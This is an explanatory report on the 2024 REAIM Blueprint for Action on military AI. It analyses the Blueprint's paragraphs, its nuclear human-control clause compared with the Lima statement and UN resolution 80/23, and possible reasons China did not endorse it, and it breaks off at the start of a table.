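# The REAIM Blueprint for Action: the 2024 Seoul document on military AI

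## What is the Blueprint for Action, and what does it ask states to do?

The Blueprint for Action is a non-binding statement on how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence. Sixty-one states endorsed it in Seoul on 10 September 2024, at the close of the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands and South Korea began the summit series in 2023. The text, which REAIM (2024) issued under the heading "Principles and Recommendations", has a short preamble and twenty numbered paragraphs. The first part of these paragraphs covers the effect of AI on international peace and security, the second covers the responsible use of AI by armed forces, and the third covers the future governance of military AI. The Blueprint applies to all kinds of military AI, from weapons to logistics, and includes a much-reported sentence on human control over nuclear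 weapons.

### Why REAIM began

Before 2023, governments discussed military AI mostly in Geneva, and mostly in terms of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Once someone has switched them on, these weapons select and attack targets without further human action. States have debated them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty. A group of governmental experts, which works by consensus, has led the work since 2017. At the end of 2025, its members still disagreed about whether the world needs new rules and whether the word "lethal" belongs in the definition (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*).

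Armies, meanwhile, were adopting AI for quite different jobs. *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2024) lists the uses that officials and experts raised at five regional meetings that year, including surveillance, target recognition, cyber operations, planning, training, back-office work and predictive maintenance (forecasting which part of a vehicle or aircraft will fail next). Most of these uses lie outside the Geneva group's mandate. Manoj Harjani, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, writes that the Netherlands and South Korea started REAIM to widen the conversation (*The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game*, RSIS, 2025).

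The first summit met in The Hague in February 2023 and produced the Call to Action. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) lists 57 endorsers, including China and the United States. The text was easy to support. Its endorsers recognised that military AI brings opportunities and risks, undertook to work to keep humans responsible for decisions, and invited states to write national strategies (REAIM, 2023). Its 25 paragraphs do not contain the terms "weapon" or "humanitarian law". Just Security reported that Brazil, India and South Africa still held back from endorsing it because they were wary of building norms outside the United Nations.

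### The Seoul summit

The organisers collected views in the first half of 2024. They met Asian governments in Singapore on 27 February, and governments from south-east Europe, the Middle East, the South Caucasus and Central Asia in Istanbul on 23 May. They held an online session for Europe and North America on 30 May, and meetings in Nairobi and Santiago in June. Before each of the four in-person meetings, participants spent a day on forecasting exercises about problems such as buying surveillance AI from a foreign supplier. Afina, who attended all five consultations, found broad agreement that international law applies, that accountability depends on people, and that many states need help building expertise. The regions differed over which risks matter most and where the process should lead. According to Just Security, 35 countries, including China, then negotiated and agreed the Blueprint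 before the summit opened.

South Korea hosted the summit on 9 and 10 September, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. South Korea's foreign ministry counted 1,952 participants from 96 countries, including 38 ministerial-level officials, according to Daum News' *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). The organisers did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024).

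The 61 endorsers included the United States, Britain, France, Japan, Pakistan and Ukraine. Roughly 30 more governments sent a representative and did not endorse, according to the Reuters reporter Joyce Lee, in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*. India and Israel were two of them, as Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024) records. (61 and 30 do not add up to 96. Presumably a few countries had companies or academics in Seoul and no government delegate. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) puts the number of states at the ministers' table at "over 90", which fits.)

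The number of endorsing states rose only slightly, from 57 in The Hague to 61 in Seoul, but the list changed. Pakistan and Ukraine endorsed the Blueprint but are not on the 2023 list. China endorsed only the 2023 Call to Action, and Malaysia seems to have done the same, since in January 2025 Harjani of RSIS counted only Singapore, Brunei and the Philippines as endorsers in South-East Asia. Probably few states, if any, have joined since the closing session, as RSIS (2026) still gave the figure as "more than 60" in February 2026.

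A state that endorses the Blueprint declares political support for it but takes on no legal duty. AFP pointed out that the text provides no penalty for a state that ignores it. The Dutch government described endorsement of the Call to Action in similarly modest terms, writing on its page *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023) that the listed countries "underline the need" to put responsible use of AI higher on the political agenda. Some paragraphs of the Blueprint restate existing law, which binds states whether or not they endorsed the document.

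### The twenty paragraphs

**Peace and security (paragraphs 1 to 6).** The endorsers affirm that military AI should not undermine international stability. They say AI may make attacks more precise, help protect civilians and make it easier to check that states keep arms-control agreements. It may also fail because of design flaws or biased data, feed an arms race, cause miscalculation, or lower the threshold for going to war.

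Paragraph 4 picks out five "high impact" uses:

- AI-enabled weapons
- decision-support systems for combat, meaning software that gathers information or proposes options to a person who decides
- cyber operations
- electronic warfare, such as jamming an enemy's radios and radar
- information operations, which aim to change what an enemy or a public believes

The Blueprint attaches no stricter duties to the five applications it lists. It says only that they "deserve particular policy attention", and it hedges even that by referring to "possible" high-impact applications which "could include" these five.

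Paragraph 5 covers weapons of mass destruction and includes the nuclear clause. In paragraph 6, the endorsers call for controls that keep harmful military AI away from "irresponsible actors" without restricting access to civilian AI. The document does not define "irresponsible actors".

**Implementation (paragraphs 7 to 12).** Paragraph 7 is about law: the UN Charter, human rights law and international humanitarian law, the body of law that limits how wars are fought. Humanitarian law obliges an attacker, among other things, to distinguish fighters from civilians. Paragraph 8 is about national strategies, policies and legislation. Paragraph 9 then sets out six principles, which the endorsers describe as not exhaustive:

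- (a) AI applications should be "ethical and human-centric".
- (b) States must apply military AI in accordance with national and international law.
- (c) Humans remain responsible and accountable for using AI and for its effects, and can never transfer that responsibility to machines.
- (d) Safeguards need to make AI reliable and trustworthy, by reducing the risk of malfunctions, unintended consequences and bias.
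- (e) Armed forces need to maintain "appropriate human involvement" in developing, deploying and using AI, with measures on human judgement and control over the use of force.
- (f) The relevant personnel should be able to "adequately understand, explain, trace and trust" what a system produces.

Paragraph 10 is the most technical part of the Blueprint. It lists testing and evaluation, which measure how well a system performs, and a process of verification, validation and accreditation. Verification checks that the system meets its specification, validation checks that it does its intended job under realistic conditions, and accreditation is an official decision that it is fit for a particular use. The paragraph also lists national oversight, continuous monitoring, training and cyber security. An army that did all of this would have a serious safety programme, but the endorsers commit only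 to "further discussions" and "promoting dialogue" on developing such measures.

In paragraph 11, the endorsers encourage legal reviews and confidence-building measures. A legal review checks whether international law permits the use of a new weapon before a state fields it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires parties to that treaty to conduct one for any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". Few states have the staff to do this, as Harjani of RSIS observes, and the Protocol does not specify a method. AI adds a difficulty, because a general-purpose technology built into many systems is harder to review than a missile. Confidence-building measures are steps that states, especially rivals, take to show each other enough of what they are doing to prevent misunderstandings. The endorsers also encourage exchanges of good practice, but describe none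 of these measures in detail.

Ministers and commentators have sometimes made these paragraphs sound firmer than they are. In Lee's Reuters report, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said the new text would include what kind of risk assessments states should make. The preamble mentions that risks need to be "identified, assessed and addressed", but no paragraph describes an assessment. Brianna Rosen, a fellow at Oxford who ran a panel in Seoul, wrote in Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024) that the document affirms that AI-enabled technologies should undergo legal review. Paragraph 11 only encourages "the development of effective legal review procedures".

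Paragraph 12 reassures the armed forces: work on responsible AI can run in parallel with research and innovation and does not hamper them.

Paragraphs 13 to 20, on **future governance**, are largely about how to continue discussions. The endorsers want a common understanding of the technology, an open discussion that allows for different security environments, help for developing countries, and a "flexible, balanced, and realistic approach". In paragraph 19, they acknowledge other forums working on the subject, including the Geneva group and the US-led Political Declaration on military AI, and stress that these should complement one another.

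Paragraph 17 covers how armed forces collect, store, process, exchange and delete the data their AI systems learn from. Harjani counts data governance among the Blueprint's three most promising points, but concedes that states have no incentive to open military data sets to outsiders. The Blueprint's language on data is weaker than that of the 2023 Call to Action from The Hague. In 2023 the endorsers affirmed that data for AI systems should be handled consistently with international law, and that "adequate data protection and data quality governance mechanisms should be established" from the early design phase. In 2024 they acknowledged a need for "further discussions on adequate data governance mechanisms". The usual description of the Blueprint as a step up from the Call to Action is therefore accurate for weapons and humanitarian law, but not for data.

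### The verbs

Diplomats choose the opening verb of each paragraph with care. Sixteen of the Blueprint's twenty paragraphs open with a verb that expresses a view. Five of these use "recognize", four use "stress", and the others use "affirm", "acknowledge", "underscore", "emphasize" or "note". Only paragraph 11 opens with "encourage".

The remaining three paragraphs open with "Commit". In paragraph 10, the endorsers commit to discussion and dialogue. In paragraph 16, they commit to international cooperation on capacity-building, meaning help for states that lack expertise, and in paragraph 20 to more dialogue, both global and regional. They do not commit anywhere in the document to testing a system, reviewing a weapon or keeping a person in charge.

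Even these commitments are phrased as invitations. The preamble ends with the words "we invite all stakeholders", and every numbered paragraph completes that sentence. Paragraph 10, read literally, invites stakeholders to commit to discussing the development of measures. The stakeholders include companies, universities and civil society as well as states.

The Blueprint uses "must" twice, in paragraphs 7 and 9(b), both times about compliance with the law. Its strongest language therefore applies where states already had binding duties.

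The verbs in the Blueprint are a better guide to what a state has promised to do next than to what it has conceded in principle. Principle 9(c), that humans can never hand responsibility to machines, is categorical even though its governing verb is only "acknowledge". A government that endorses the text has accepted the invitation in it, and critics can later quote the text back at that government.

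### An example: software that proposes targets

Suppose an army buys a decision-support system for targeting. The software combines drone video with intercepted phone signals, estimates how likely each building or person is to be a military target, and gives an officer a ranked list. The officer approves or rejects each entry, and a separate crew carries out the strikes. Armies already use similar software. Shortly before the summit, Stop Killer Robots' *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?* (2024) cited a system that suggested human targets to Israeli forces in Gaza, and American use of decision-support systems to identify military objects in Iraq and Syria.

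Because a person approves every strike, this system is not an autonomous weapon and falls outside the Geneva talks. The Blueprint explicitly includes such systems in paragraph 4.

Before an army buys a program that ranks targets, paragraph 8 suggests that the defence ministry have a policy on such tools, and paragraph 11 encourages a legal review. The ministry's lawyers then have to decide whether the program is a "means or method of warfare". Paragraph 11 doesn't prevent them from classing it as office software, in which case there will be no review. Paragraph 10 names the kinds of test the army might run but sets no pass mark, so the buyer decides how many wrong entries per hundred are tolerable. The program's scores may be badly off if the supplier trained it on data from a different war, among people who live and move differently. Paragraph 17 offers further discussions of this problem.

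Once the system is in use, the firmest provisions are paragraphs 7 and 9(b). Humanitarian law applies to each strike, as it did before Seoul, so a high score does not by itself entitle anyone to attack. Under 9(c) nobody can blame the software for a mistake, but the principle does not settle whether the blame lies with the officer who approved the strike, the commander who set the cut-off score or the ministry that bought the product. Principle 9(f) may be the most demanding in practice, although it only requires the officer to understand the output "adequately". An officer who sees a score and no reasons can hardly explain why a name is on the list, so an army that took 9(f) seriously would refuse to buy a system built that way.

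Paragraph 9(e) calls for "appropriate" human involvement. One officer might spend an hour on each entry, watching the footage and asking for a second source, while another clears forty entries in ten minutes. A human is involved in both cases. Most people would want a document like this to say whether the second officer's involvement is appropriate, but the endorsers left that open. They also dropped a phrase from the Call to Action that would have helped, which described human oversight "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". The Pathways to Action, which REAIM (2026) issued at the third summit, restores some of this by naming factors to weigh, including training and fatigue, but it doesn't set a threshold either.

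The gap reflects a disagreement among states, which have argued in Geneva for years over how much human control the law requires. In 2025 most of them came to favour the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" but disagreed over what it meant. Pakistan held that humanitarian law already implicitly requires such control. The United States held that it is useful guidance for complying with the law but not a requirement in itself, as Bruun and colleagues report. Both countries endorsed the Blueprint, whose phrase "appropriate human involvement" each can interpret in its own way. If the wording had been more exact, one of them would probably not have endorsed it.

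### Whether vagueness is a fault

Critics objected to this wording. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, said the important questions are whether current practice is acceptable and what the criteria for "responsible" use are. If states cannot address those, the group wrote, "there seems to be little utility in these discussions." The Blueprint uses "responsible" throughout but gives no criteria for it. Paragraph 9 comes closest to a definition, but several of its principles rely on other undefined words, such as "ethical", "appropriate" and "adequately".

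Rosen made a milder complaint for the Carnegie Council, calling the principles the lowest common denominator of what the participants could accept. She was struck that some 30 governments declined to endorse even those. Kenneth Payne of King's College London told her panel that people discussing norms easily pick "the low-hanging fruit" but struggle to get much further.

Giacomo Persi Paoli, who heads the security and technology programme at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defended the slow pace. Lee reported that he called the Blueprint "an incremental step forward" and warned of a very high risk that many countries would not engage if the process went "too fast, too soon". Singapore's defence minister, Ng Eng Hen, was enthusiastic about the text but named the underlying obstacle. *Dr Ng* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Defence, quotes him as saying that every country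 will want to get as much out of military AI as it can, to have "an edge over their adversaries". A government that expects an edge from a targeting system has little reason to accept a numerical limit on it, especially in a forum where some rivals are absent.

There is some support for Persi Paoli's view. In 2026, the organisers offered a more concrete text and fewer states endorsed it. Afina, who had advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, Dawn reported. The Seoul result is harder to interpret. About 30 governments attended but declined to endorse the Blueprint, despite its vague wording. The Blueprint also received slightly more endorsements than the Call to Action, even though it says more, especially about weapons.

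Persi Paoli's defence justifies leaving "appropriate" undefined in 2024 if someone defines it later. The hosts also presented the Blueprint as a first step. In *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul* (Cho, 2024), South Korea's foreign minister told the delegates, "The Blueprint is our foundation, and we must now build upon it," and promised to turn the principles into concrete actions.

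## What does the nuclear clause commit states to?

The nuclear clause is the second half of paragraph 5, after a passage on keeping AI from helping anyone spread weapons of mass destruction. The endorsers declare that people must keep control of the critical steps in using nuclear weapons, including those that lead up to a leader's decision and those that carry it out. They do not rule out AI in any of these steps, and they leave each government to decide which steps are critical.

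### Reading the clause

In the text REAIM published, the clause begins "it is especially crucial to maintain", but the drafters did not specify who must do the maintaining. Only four of the 61 endorsers have nuclear weapons (France, Pakistan, Britain and the United States), so for the other 57 the clause is mostly an opinion about how other states should behave.

Those four should maintain "human control and involvement". Control suggests that a person can stop or change what is happening, while involvement might mean only reading a screen and passing the message on. The "and" implies that a state should have both, but the Blueprint defines neither. Officials often speak instead of a "human in the loop", meaning that a system cannot take a given step until a person has authorised it. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last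 reviewed in July 2026, contrasts this with a human "on the loop", who can step in to stop an automated action but whose approval the system does not need. The Blueprint uses neither term, so a government could probably claim that either arrangement satisfies the clause.

Human control has to cover "all actions critical to" a nuclear decision. The Blueprint doesn't list which actions are critical, so the commitment is much weaker than the word "all" suggests. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that no state, with or without nuclear weapons, had fully specified which actions must stay under human control.

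The phrase "informing and executing" gives the clause its broadest reach. Informing a decision includes detecting an attack and advising the leader. Executing it includes sending the order and launching the weapons. These activities make up most of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the system of sensors, links, people and procedures through which leaders receive warnings, make decisions and send orders to nuclear forces.

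The clause calls decisions about using nuclear weapons "sovereign", meaning that they belong to the state that owns the weapons. No ally or UN body gains a right to check how that state has arranged its command. The word also assumes that a government may decide to use nuclear weapons, an assumption that many governments without them find objectionable. That is presumably why the drafters added that the clause is "without prejudice to" the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons.

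The clause allows a nuclear-armed endorser to put AI into its radars, planning software and communications, so long as people keep control of whatever the state regards as critical. It is therefore not a ban on AI in nuclear control. News coverage made this hard to see. AFP quoted the Seoul declaration as calling for human control "for all actions... concerning nuclear weapons employment", leaving out the words "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". Without those words, the commitment appears to cover every action, and readers cannot tell that it includes the warnings and advice a leader receives.

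### Where the wording came from

In January 2021 a US advisory body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, recommended a simpler pledge, in which key states would affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". France, Britain and the United States chose broader language in July 2022, in a working paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 treaty that recognises five nuclear-weapon states. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an earlier SIPRI paper (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan 2025), traces the Seoul clause to that document, in which the three governments undertook in the same words to maintain human control. The 2022 sentence is a firmer promise than the Blueprint's "it is especially crucial" because the governments made it in their own names.

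The United States then included the sentence in the February 2023 draft of its Political Declaration on military AI, but had removed it by November, when it opened the declaration to other states. According to the State Department's account of the launch, consultations with allies had suggested that AI and nuclear weapons needed "much more discussion". The resistance came from officials of states without nuclear weapons. Su, Wan and colleagues report that in closed meetings these officials worried that a rule about human control might legitimise a nuclear strike so long as a human ordered it.

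Ten months later, 57 states without nuclear weapons endorsed the same wording in Seoul. The reservation about a nuclear-free world probably helped. It may also have helped that the wording was now only half a paragraph in a long document about other things.

### Seoul and Lima compared

In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms-control official at the US State Department, asked China and Russia to match the American, British and French commitment, The News International reported. China did so in part on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

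Biden and Xi's wording covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the Blueprint's also covers critical actions before and after that decision. Both rule out a machine that decides by itself to start a nuclear war, but they differ a good deal over the kinds of AI that armed forces are more likely to buy.

Suppose a satellite detects a burst of heat over an adversary's missile field, and software classifies it as a launch. Under the Lima wording, the software may do this alone, because a leader still decides whether to fire. The Seoul wording also covers "informing" the decision, which includes the classification, and few facts are more critical to that decision than whether an attack has begun. So a person should be able to examine the sensor data and overrule the software. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated early-warning system malfunctioned and reported incoming American missiles.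 Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm. Under the Lima wording, a government could automate Petrov's job. A government that had endorsed the Blueprint would first have to argue that the job was not critical. It might be able to do so if, like the United States, it relied on several independent sensors, since it could then say that no single classifier was decisive.

Now suppose the attack looks real, and a program ranks the possible responses for the leader. The leader makes the choice, which satisfies the Lima statement. But someone with ten minutes may read only the top of the list, so ranking "wait for confirmation" ninth could heavily influence the decision. "Informing" covers that ranking. A government could still reply that its officers wrote all the options long before and that sorting them is clerical work. American commanders nominate and vet nuclear targets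 in advance, and the defence secretary approves the plans. If that advance work counts as human control over "informing", software could rank the options unsupervised during the crisis.

After the decision, software might route the launch order over whichever satellite, radio and cable links still work. The Lima wording does not apply here, since the decision is over. "Executing" does cover the transmission, but this is where "critical" leaves most room. Making an officer choose every link would slow the message down and probably make it less likely to arrive. Most governments would put people at the two ends, one to authenticate the order and others to launch, and let software handle what lies between. That seems a fair reading of the clause as long as the software cannot alter, delay or invent an order. (A cancellation would travel over the same links. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022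 covers decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use, whereas the Blueprint has only "employment".)

A harder case is a retaliation system that a leader switches on in advance and that later fires without further human approval. Under Lima, the leader could claim to have made the decision when switching the system on. That claim is weaker under the Blueprint, because a person must also keep control of the actions critical to executing the decision.

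### A human in the loop can still be wrong

A government could satisfy the clause in every one of these cases and still start a nuclear war by mistake, an objection that researchers at SIPRI and the Arms Control Association have made repeatedly. The officer who checks the warning may accept it without scrutiny, a habit psychologists call automation bias. Su, Wan and colleagues worry that operators will, over time, mistake software's suggestions for their own judgement. The earlier SIPRI paper adds the opposite danger, that an operator may distrust a correct warning.

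There are particular reasons to expect bad outputs in this field. Nuclear crises have been rare, so developers have little real data for training or testing a system. It is often hard to find out why a model reached its conclusion, and an enemy may have tampered with the data.

The Blueprint also has no equivalent of a separate practice in the 2022 working paper, which called for procedures to give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action" in a crisis. Leaders may have only seconds to decide. During the conflict of May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance at Pakistan, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Nobody can examine much evidence in that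 time, and a government in that position has a strong incentive to automate the assessment.

The clause also covers only a state's own nuclear decisions. It does not apply to AI that helps conventional missiles find an adversary's mobile launchers, even though a government that fears losing its launchers may be tempted to use them early. AI-guided Ukrainian drones have already damaged Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers.

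The underlying problem is that the clause does not define human control. Some governments may equate it with a human in the loop, others with a human on the loop. The researchers Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan, quoted by Su, Wan and colleagues, think that without benchmarks such pledges offer "little more than an illusion of safety".

That criticism goes a little too far. The Arms Control Association, which shares most of these concerns, still describes the national commitments as "meaningful first steps". Harjani of RSIS listed human control over nuclear use first among the Blueprint's three points that could help norms develop. The clause also brought in Pakistan, which the NPT could not easily have done. Pakistan, India and Israel are not parties to the treaty, so diplomats have few places to discuss nuclear risks with all of them. Pakistan has since told the UN that it supports human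 control over decisions about using nuclear weapons and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it.

A shared minimum also lets other governments question a nuclear-armed endorser that announces an AI-based warning system. They can ask which parts of the system the endorser considers critical and who controls them. The objection is still right about what the clause leaves undone, and the minimum is worth much more if the nuclear powers answer such questions.

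### How the nuclear powers voted in 2025

In September 2025 the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body the Netherlands launched in 2023, recommended a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons. That autumn Mexico brought a less ambitious proposal to the UN General Assembly, which became resolution 80/23. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes it as the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

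The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) does not bind states, but its language is stronger than the Blueprint's. It "demands" human control and oversight over NC3 systems, with or without AI, and does not limit that demand with the word "critical". It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to explain, as far as national security allows, how they carry out those policies.

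The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* names the states that voted against it, and RSIS lists China, India and Pakistan among those that abstained.

| State | Blueprint | Resolution 80/23 | What it has said humans should control |
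|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Endorsed | Against | Informing and executing the decision |
| Britain | Endorsed | Against | Informing and executing the decision |
| France | Endorsed | Against | Informing and executing the decision |
| Pakistan | Endorsed | Abstained | Informing and executing the decision |
| China | Did not endorse | Abstained | The decision |
| India | Did not endorse | Abstained | The decision |
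| Russia | Did not endorse | Against | Humans play a "decisive role" |
| Israel | Did not endorse | Against | No statement listed by the Arms Control Association |
| North Korea | Did not endorse | Against | No statement listed by the Arms Control Association |

The three governments that wrote the human-control sentence in 2022 voted against a resolution demanding human control. The only reason they gave in their joint statement, France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), was that the resolution did "not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. They then repeated the 2022 sentence almost word for word. But the resolution would also have reduced some of the discretion that the word "critical" allows them, because its demand covered whole NC3 systems and it asked states to publish how those systems are controlled.

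Other governments had mixed feelings about the text, judging by an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Egypt voted in favour but regretted that Mexico had given up much of its ambition to seek agreement, only for the nuclear-weapon states to "turn their back" anyway. Switzerland also voted in favour but complained that the resolution overlooked what is specific about human control in the nuclear field. Japan abstained, citing the need to balance risks and opportunities. The Assembly put the subject on the provisional agenda for its 2026 session.

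### Statements in 2026

The Pathways to Action of February 2026 appears to have no nuclear clause. The Arms Control Association's list of such commitments, updated five months later, cites the Blueprint for all four of its nuclear-armed endorsers and does not mention the Pathways. The states that endorsed the Pathways did not repudiate the Blueprint's wording. In the text published by the Spanish Foreign Ministry, they say they are building on the Blueprint and that "the time has come to take steps towards operationalization" of its principles.

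In February 2026 India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control". His statement is close to the Lima wording and does not cover warnings or advice.

In its national report to the 2026 NPT Review Conference, Russia said that human involvement and judgement play a decisive role in its nuclear forces, under strict oversight by the country's leaders. Russia has opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because, it argues, international law does not clearly define them. It is therefore unlikely to welcome the Blueprint's wording as a common standard.

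The Trump administration promised that there would always be a human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This wording keeps the two verbs that make the Seoul clause broader than the Lima one, but omits "all actions critical to". The omission could mean that a human must now authorise every step, critical or not, or that one human somewhere in the process is enough. France's report recalled the 2022 commitment.

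Donald Trump and Xi do not seem to have renewed the Lima statement. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association's entry for China lists the 2024 meeting and a November 2025 white paper, but no joint statement with Trump. The association also found no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put human control into practice.

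## Why did China not endorse the Blueprint?

The Chinese government does not seem to have explained its decision in public. Outside analysts have suggested half a dozen reasons. The one that best fits China's conduct before and after Seoul is a general reluctance to accept commitments that might limit its armed forces later. The nuclear clause was probably only part of the problem, because in 2026 China also declined to endorse a REAIM document that had no such clause.

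### What China did and said in Seoul

Ma Shengkun, a deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, led the Chinese delegation. According to *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), a report in the state-run Global Times, he asked all countries, especially the major powers, to use military AI prudently, respect one another's security concerns and avoid an arms race. He also recommended risk assessments, personnel training and "graded" management, meaning stricter controls for riskier systems. Very little of what he proposed conflicts with the Blueprint.

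Chinese academics also took part. *CISS Experts Attend the Second REAIM Summit* (2024) describes a session on military AI that CISS, Tsinghua University's security research centre, ran with speakers from Peking University, the AI company Anthropic and the UN's disarmament research institute.

At the Chinese foreign ministry's daily briefing the day after the summit, a Dragon TV reporter noted that China had attended and asked for details. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, listed China's principles for governing AI, including prudence, a "people-centered approach" and multilateralism, and said the other parties had recognised them well. The ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), shows that nobody asked why China had not endorsed the Blueprint, and Mao did not mention it. Fortune (2024) reported that the Chinese embassy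 in Seoul had not immediately answered a request for comment. Global Times complained that foreign media had "hyped" China's refusal, but did not explain it.

China did not give an explanation later, either. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department lists its position documents in *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, and none is about the Seoul summit. China's April 2025 statement to the UN on military AI, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security*, does not mention REAIM.

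### China's stated position

China had published its views on military AI well before the summit. *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), which its Ministry of Foreign Affairs submitted to the Geneva talks on conventional weapons, asked states to keep "relevant weapon systems" under human control and ensure that people can suspend them at any time. It also called for humans to bear final responsibility and for new weapons to comply with humanitarian law. The Blueprint has close equivalents for most of this, and China's request that people be able to stop a weapon at any time is more specific than the Blueprint's "appropriate human involvement". China therefore probably didn't stay out because it disagreed with the basic principles.

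The Blueprint is broader in scope, though. China's paper requires human control of "relevant weapon systems", while the Blueprint calls for human involvement in military AI generally, including software that only advises a commander. A government could accept China's wording and still argue that a program for ranking targets is not a weapon, or not a relevant one.

China also cares about who writes the rules and who gets the technology. In the 2021 paper, it called for a "universal international regime" and objected to "overstretching the notion of national security", presumably a complaint about American restrictions on technology. In October 2023, between the first two REAIM summits, Xi Jinping put forward the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Its only sentence on armed forces calls for them to be "prudent and responsible". The initiative also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct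 other countries' development of AI, and supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. China therefore had its own proposal to promote in Seoul, and its delegates cited it at the ministers' roundtable, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs made the point about forums more sharply in its November 2025 arms control white paper, which said that rules made by "certain country blocs" cannot replace norms that everyone accepts. The passage covers outer space, cyberspace and AI together and doesn't name a particular process. REAIM's organisers invited every state except Russia, so it is unclear whether Beijing sees their summits as the work of such a bloc.

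Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation to A Coruña in February 2026, repeated most of these positions there. According to the ministry's account, translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, he urged countries to "abandon the obsession with absolute military advantage" and to keep relevant weapon systems under human control. He said China would keep building AI into its own forces while staying out of any arms race and keeping its policy transparent. The account does not include a reason for declining that summit's document. Four months later, at UN talks in Geneva, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, again asked for human control of weapons and a larger role for the UN, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

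### The explanations outsiders offer

The fullest set of explanations comes from Tong Zhao, a nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who spoke to the South China Morning Post that month. His comments appear in APLN's *Why US-China Rivalry ‘Impedes’ Global Efforts to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, a post by a network of which he is a member. He thinks China likes to join international discussions but is extremely cautious about specific commitments "that might tie its hands in the future". He suggested several other motives too:

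- China may fear that endorsing human control of nuclear weapons would bring pressure to reveal more about its arsenal and its command system.
- It may be holding back from international rules to protest against American export controls on advanced chips.
- It may not want to support a mostly Western-led event organised by a US ally.
- It may not want to back a proposition that it knows Russia opposes.

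Zhao found it hard to tell whether the nuclear clause was the main obstacle, because the Blueprint contains many other general commitments that China is not ready to make.

Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, told Fox News (2024) that China is always wary of international agreements it has not designed or helped shape. In his view, Beijing sees all such efforts as attempts to stop it from gaining a military edge through AI.

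The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada also connects the refusal to chips, but differently from Zhao. It argues that American restrictions have made it harder for China to produce the most advanced semiconductors, which military AI needs, so Beijing is reluctant to accept anything else that might slow it down. The foundation also thinks China prefers UN frameworks to agreements it sees as Western-dominated, and notes that two months before Seoul the General Assembly had adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI expertise.

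The most detailed Chinese account, by Beijing Daily reporter Jin Liang, concerns the 2026 refusal rather than the 2024 one. According to Geopolitechs' summary, Jin argued that China doubted the vague wording of principles such as "responsible use", saw nothing in the text to offset the advantage of countries that had moved first, and needed room to develop its own military AI. These considerations may also have applied in 2024, but Jin did not say so, and a newspaper reporter does not speak for the foreign ministry. Vagueness would also be an odd reason to reject the Blueprint, since China had endorsed the even vaguer Call to Action.

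### Testing the explanations

Since early 2023 China has had to respond to at least seven international texts on military AI or on human control of nuclear weapons.

| Date | Text | Sponsor or host | Main content | China's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to Action | The Netherlands, with South Korea | General principles, no nuclear clause | Endorsed |
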